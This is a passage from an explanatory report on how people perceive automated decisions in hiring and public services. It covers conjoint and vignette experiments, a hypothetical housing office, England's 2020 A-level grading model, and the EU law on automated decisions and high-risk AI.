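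The type of job limits how far the hiring results apply. Jabarian himself thinks voice AI currently suits structured roles with many applicants. People who apply to several call centres at once have good reason to value speed, and the work is largely talking to strangers on the phone. Someone who hopes to spend ten years at a small firm may want to meet the people there, and an interview is also the applicant's chance to judge the employer.

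The largest difference between these experiments and the scenarios is still how much authority the machine had. Only one machine in these experiments had the final say over individuals when the alternative was something other than a discussion among themselves, and it redistributed a few euros among students. In the Philippines a recruiter made every hiring decision, and the American applicants knew only who would assess their recordings. The hiring experiments do not show how many applicants would have stayed if the AI had also decided who got the job.

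## Using decision systems in workplaces and public services

In the Philippine recruitment experiment, software conducted the interview and a recruiter decided who got the job. Hiring is several tasks, so the company could not have found that arrangement by asking whether hiring is a mechanical or a human task. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that "matching" people to jobs covers several decisions, such as finding candidates, estimating whether someone meets the stated requirements and recommending an interview. Each uses different information and has different consequences, and a system can score well on the final result even when one of the earlier steps has failed.

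Most decisions in workplaces and public services combine mechanical and human tasks. Someone choosing where to use software should therefore assess each stage separately: collecting the facts, calculating, weighing the affected person's circumstances, deciding, explaining the decision and hearing appeals.

### An invented example: one housing office, two decisions

The table shows how a hypothetical housing office in an EU city could divide its work between software and staff. The office repairs flats and exempts tenants in hardship from part of their rent. Its manager might otherwise suppose that scheduling repairs is mechanical and granting exemptions is human, and so buy software for the repairs and leave the exemptions to staff.

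| Stage | Scheduling a repair | Granting a hardship exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting facts | The tenant reports a fault, and software looks up the boiler's age | The tenant uploads payslips, and software reads the amounts |
| Calculating | Software ranks jobs by urgency and plans the route | Software works out what the tenant has left after rent |
| Weighing circumstances | A clerk moves a family with a newborn up the list | An officer considers costs that the formula leaves out |
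| Deciding | Software books the visit | Software grants clear cases, and an officer decides the rest |
| Explaining | A text message gives the date and the reason for it | The officer writes which facts counted and what would change the result |
| Hearing appeals | The tenant phones the clerk | A different officer looks at the case afresh and can overturn the decision |

Suppose the office grants an exemption to anyone with less than €900 a month left after rent. Mira has €940, so she doesn't qualify under the formula. But she spends €120 a month travelling to hospital for dialysis, which leaves her €820. The software read her payslips and did the sum correctly, so a more accurate program would give the same answer. The office could add hospital travel to the formula, and it should if many tenants have that cost, but sooner or later someone will have a cost that nobody thought of.

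Prioritizing repairs also takes some judgment. Putting a leaking pipe ahead of a broken heater may be right for most households but wrong for one with a newborn. Such cases are less common than unusual finances, so one clerk with a phone may be enough to handle them.

Evidence from a workplace supports using software for the calculating stage. Chugunova and Sele describe a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where warehouse workers collect goods from a list. The workers thought the lists were fairer when an algorithm assigned them than when human managers did, and productivity rose. Unlike vignette readers, these workers were subject to the decisions, though a list of goods matters much less to a worker than her pay or her job.

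The office can save time on exemptions by letting software approve applications but not reject them. If 600 of 1,000 applicants are clearly under the limit and an officer needs half an hour for each case, examining only the other 400 takes 200 hours instead of 500. People may not find automatic approvals any fairer than automatic rejections, since Newman and colleagues found about the same gap for promotions as for layoffs. The better reason for the arrangement is that a tenant who is wrongly rejected could lose her home, while a mistaken approval costs the office some rent.

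### Who has the final say

An organization can decide how much authority to give software separately from which stages to give it. Chugunova and Sele found that many experiments showing aversion asked people to choose whether a human or a machine would make the decision. The aversion often shrank when the machine only advised. In one medical experiment, it disappeared when the researchers described an AI as supporting the doctor instead of replacing her. In another, people chose a doctor advised by a computer to make a moral decision more often than a doctor or a computer alone.

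Chugunova and Sele reach the same conclusion in the later version of the review, which covers 138 experiments. The 2020 version left open whether people want a human who really decides or would be satisfied with one who is involved only in name.

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) tested this with 1,598 people in the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about three public decisions. In one, the police predict where violent assaults will happen and decide whether to search everyone in a small area. In another, a school admits pupils according to their chances of graduating. In the third, an immigration officer sends refugees to places where they are likely to find work.

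The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four procedures, which stayed the same across the three decisions. In one, a human analysed the case and decided without a computer. In another, a computer did both and nobody could override it. In the other two, a computer made a prediction and a human made the final decision. In one of these, the human always made a separate analysis, while in the other the human did so only sometimes and otherwise relied on the computer. The table shows how fair participants thought each procedure was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

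| Procedure | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Computer, and human always analyses | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Computer, and human sometimes analyses | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Computer alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People thought the computer with a fully involved human was fairest and the computer alone least fair. The differences were small, though. Even the computer alone scored above the middle of the scale, only 0.25 points behind the human alone. Lee found a gap of 1.58 points for hiring. For police searches, there was no gap between the human and the computer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses of authority, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

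Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be. They rated the computer with a fully involved human highest, and this explained more than half of that procedure's lead over the human alone. Expected accuracy hardly explained the dislike of full automation. The computer alone was 0.25 points behind the human alone before the researchers accounted for expected accuracy and 0.21 afterwards. Some people therefore seem to object to leaving a public decision to a computer even when they expect it to be about as accurate as an official. However, each participant gave the two ratings one after the other, so a general liking for a procedure could have raised both.

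The procedure that people think is fairest saves the housing office no labour, because an official still analyses every case, and the office also has to pay for the software. The version that does save labour, in which an official only sometimes reviews cases, scored about the same as having no computer. That might encourage an office that wants to save time without making people think worse of it, but it also means that people may accept very little human review.

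### What job seekers want from a hiring system

Most of this research holds the machine's performance fixed or doesn't state it, so it can't show how much accuracy people would give up to have a human involved. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) varied both accuracy and human involvement in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Their 1,919 participants were looking for work in the United States, and about three quarters said an AI had evaluated them before.

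The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems differed in who made the decision and in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also differed in whether they offered an explanation, an independent audit for bias, the option of a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out) and a human review after a rejection (an appeal).

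Participants chose 57.9% of the systems that had an appeal and 42.3% of those that didn't. The researchers set each feature at random, so the other features balance out on average and the appeal accounts for the difference of 15.6 percentage points.

| Change to the system | Effect on being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
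| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Involving a human mattered about as much as preventing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. An appeal and an opt-out together mattered roughly as much as involving a human, if their effects can be added. The audit mattered least, perhaps because it checks for unfairness between groups and gives rejected applicants no way to act on their own cases.

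Wang and colleagues wanted to know why people value these features. An appeal was worth 15.0 points at the lowest error rate and almost exactly the same at the highest. If people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, an appeal should have been worth more when there were more mistakes to correct. For example, if appeals reversed half of all wrongful rejections, they would help 5 out of 100 qualified applicants at an error rate of 10% and 15 at 30%.

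Wang and colleagues decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points would be too small to matter. For the appeal, the 90% interval for the change ran from −2.0 to 2.2 points, well within that limit. The opt-out and the audit also passed the test, and the explanation showed the same pattern. Human involvement did not pass, because its value was about 4.6 points lower at the highest error rate. If people wanted a human mainly to catch mistakes, one would expect its value to be higher there.

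The researchers conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, for instance as a sign of respect. Participants may also simply have counted the attractive features in each column. Someone who compares twelve short phrases and then moves on to the next pair may not work out that an appeal is more useful when errors are common. Wang and colleagues also suggest that people may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer errors than stated.

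One comparison suggests that participants thought little about what the human would do. When the AI screens applicants first, the human never sees the people it rejects and so cannot reverse those decisions. Participants still valued this arrangement nearly as much as one in which the human decides every case, and the small difference did not grow with the error rate.

These hypothetical choices were between two systems, and participants could not refuse both. Participants also didn't have to spend time on an appeal or risk losing it, as they would in reality. Disapproval of an employer's methods probably won't fully show in its application numbers, because people who need a job will apply anyway. On five-point scales, participants' intention to apply to employers that use AI averaged 3.24, but their belief that such employers have the right to decide this way averaged 2.85.

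### When human review exists only on paper

In both experiments, people viewed decisions more favorably when a human was involved, even one who did little or could do little. This makes it tempting to add human review in name only. Suppose the housing office has software decide all 1,000 exemption cases and gives an officer three minutes to approve each result. The work takes 50 hours instead of 500, and the office can truthfully write that an officer approved every decision, but three minutes is too little time for the officer to learn about Mira's dialysis.

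Even a reviewer with more time may not notice the software's mistakes. Chugunova and Sele call this automation bias. In one study, professionals reading mammograms missed cancers that the detection software had failed to mark. In another, experienced air traffic controllers were less likely to spot a conflict between aircraft when the system had not flagged it than when they handled the traffic manually. Neither experience with the system nor sharing the work with a colleague seems to solve the problem. Reminding people that they are responsible for the result seems to help, as does training them to divide their attention.

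Reviewers can also make decisions worse by intervening. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which adding a human made people more willing to use an automated decision but made the decisions less accurate. So an office can't judge its reviewers only by how often they overrule the software. It would learn more by mixing in some cases with known mistakes and counting how many of those mistakes the reviewers catch and how many correct results they wrongly change.

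Chugunova and Sele ask whether it would be defensible to let people think that humans are still involved if nominal involvement were enough to gain their acceptance. This seems hard to defend, because a tenant who reads that an officer has considered her case has less reason to appeal, and she may give up her only chance to have someone hear about her circumstances.

### England's exam grades in 2020

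In 2020, the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, thought these grades were too generous overall and used a statistical model to keep results in line with earlier years.

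For larger classes, the model used only the teachers' rankings, not their grades. It took the school's recent results in that subject, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and calculated how many of each grade the school should receive. It then assigned the grades by rank. If a class of 20 was due one A and five Bs, for example, the top pupil got the A and the next five got Bs. A school's poor record could therefore limit the grade of even an outstanding pupil.

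When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, and more than 3% were lower by at least two grades. Classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, because the model did not work well for small groups. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives. After protests, the government abandoned the model on 17 August and gave pupils their teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

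The task looked mechanical because it involved calculating a number from past results. The model did this well for the country as a whole, with about 28% of grades at A or A*, close to 25% in 2019. But each pupil needed an estimate of how well she herself would have done in an exam she never sat, and nobody looked at her work after the ranking. A school could appeal if the data were wrong or its past results were unrepresentative, but a pupil could not appeal just because she was better than the model predicted.

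This case shows what can happen when an authority tests a system for accuracy across a population and then uses it to decide about individuals, with no stage for considering what is particular to each person. The use of a model may not have been the only reason people objected. Many pupils had lost university places, and a committee of officials that lowered 39% of grades would also have faced protests.

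### Popular systems and good systems

The teachers' grades were much more popular than the model's, but not necessarily more accurate. They sharply raised the share of A and A* grades, to about 38%, which almost certainly overstated how well pupils would have done in exams. The teachers' grades may still have been fairer to individuals, but nobody can check this because the exams were not held.

An organisation needs separate evidence for whether people accept a decision system and whether its use is justified. It can use fairness ratings to judge whether people will complain, refuse to cooperate or feel humiliated, which are good reasons to care about the ratings. But the ratings don't show whether the system is biased or how often it is wrong.

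Chugunova and Sele describe a CV-screening program that marked down candidates from less prestigious universities. An applicant who learned this would probably call the program biased and ask for a human evaluator. It would be legitimate to complain about the penalty, but the company's human evaluators would have marked those candidates down even more, and the candidates did better under the program.

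People can also trust an unreliable program. In another study in the review, students trained in machine learning saw how a program had sorted photographs of wolves and huskies. Most trusted it despite seeing some of its mistakes, but they lost confidence when they learned that it relied partly on whether there was snow in the background. The housing office should therefore find out what its software relies on before asking tenants whether they like it.

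Earlier experiments showed that people prefer a system called an "algorithm" to one called a "chatbot", and accept a machine more readily when its task is described as measurable. An organisation could therefore make a system more popular by changing the wording, without improving the system.

A new description of a system informs people if it is true and helps them judge the system. The housing office might tell tenants that its software plans repairs by the type of fault and the distance between flats, and that a clerk can change the order. Some tenants will then like the system better, with good reason. If the office renames its exemption software "the care assistant", tenants may also like it better, but without having learned how it makes decisions.

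Descriptions that are true but leave something out are difficult to judge. "We assess every application against the same objective criteria" is true of the formula that turned Mira down. But it suggests to her that the criteria include everything important, and it doesn't mention that she can ask for an exception. One practical test is whether people would still accept the system if they learned what the description omits and why the office chose those words. If not, the wording is manipulative.

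### What the law requires

European law regulates automated decisions mostly by their effects on people, not by whether the task needs calculation or intuition. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing Mira's exemption would almost certainly have such an effect, although the calculation is trivial, while choosing the order of routine repairs probably would not, even if it takes very sophisticated software.

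The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach argue that authorities that rely on a law to justify full automation should also consider the psychological burden on the people affected.

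Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule this way. In a case about a German credit agency, it held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having an officer spend three minutes approving each result may therefore not exempt a system from Article 22.

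The European Commission has proposed a change to Article 22 that, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), would stop it from working as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations between the EU institutions were still to come. The existing Article 22 continues to apply in the meantime.

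The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as "high-risk", including AI for recruiting people, evaluating their performance at work, grading students and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Organisations that use these systems must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act also mentions the danger of relying too much on the system's output.

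The Act's high-risk list seems to match the distinction between mechanical and human tasks only in part. Lee's call centre system would be on the list, and her factory system probably would not. But the list also covers software that allocates work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits. If the factory assigned checks by how fast each worker had done them before, the system would probably be high-risk, even though the task would be just as mechanical. The Act does distinguish between stages to some extent, since a system that only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk group, unless it profiles people.

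These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and education, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope. The regulation also warns that biased tools for scoring applications for public permits or licences can keep some groups from using public services, and it lets more organisations process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct such bias.

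New York City has taken a different approach to hiring with Local Law 144, which requires employers to get a bias audit of certain automated tools. Job seekers in the conjoint experiment valued bias audits least of the features tested. Employers must also tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the city's rules do not require employers to provide one.
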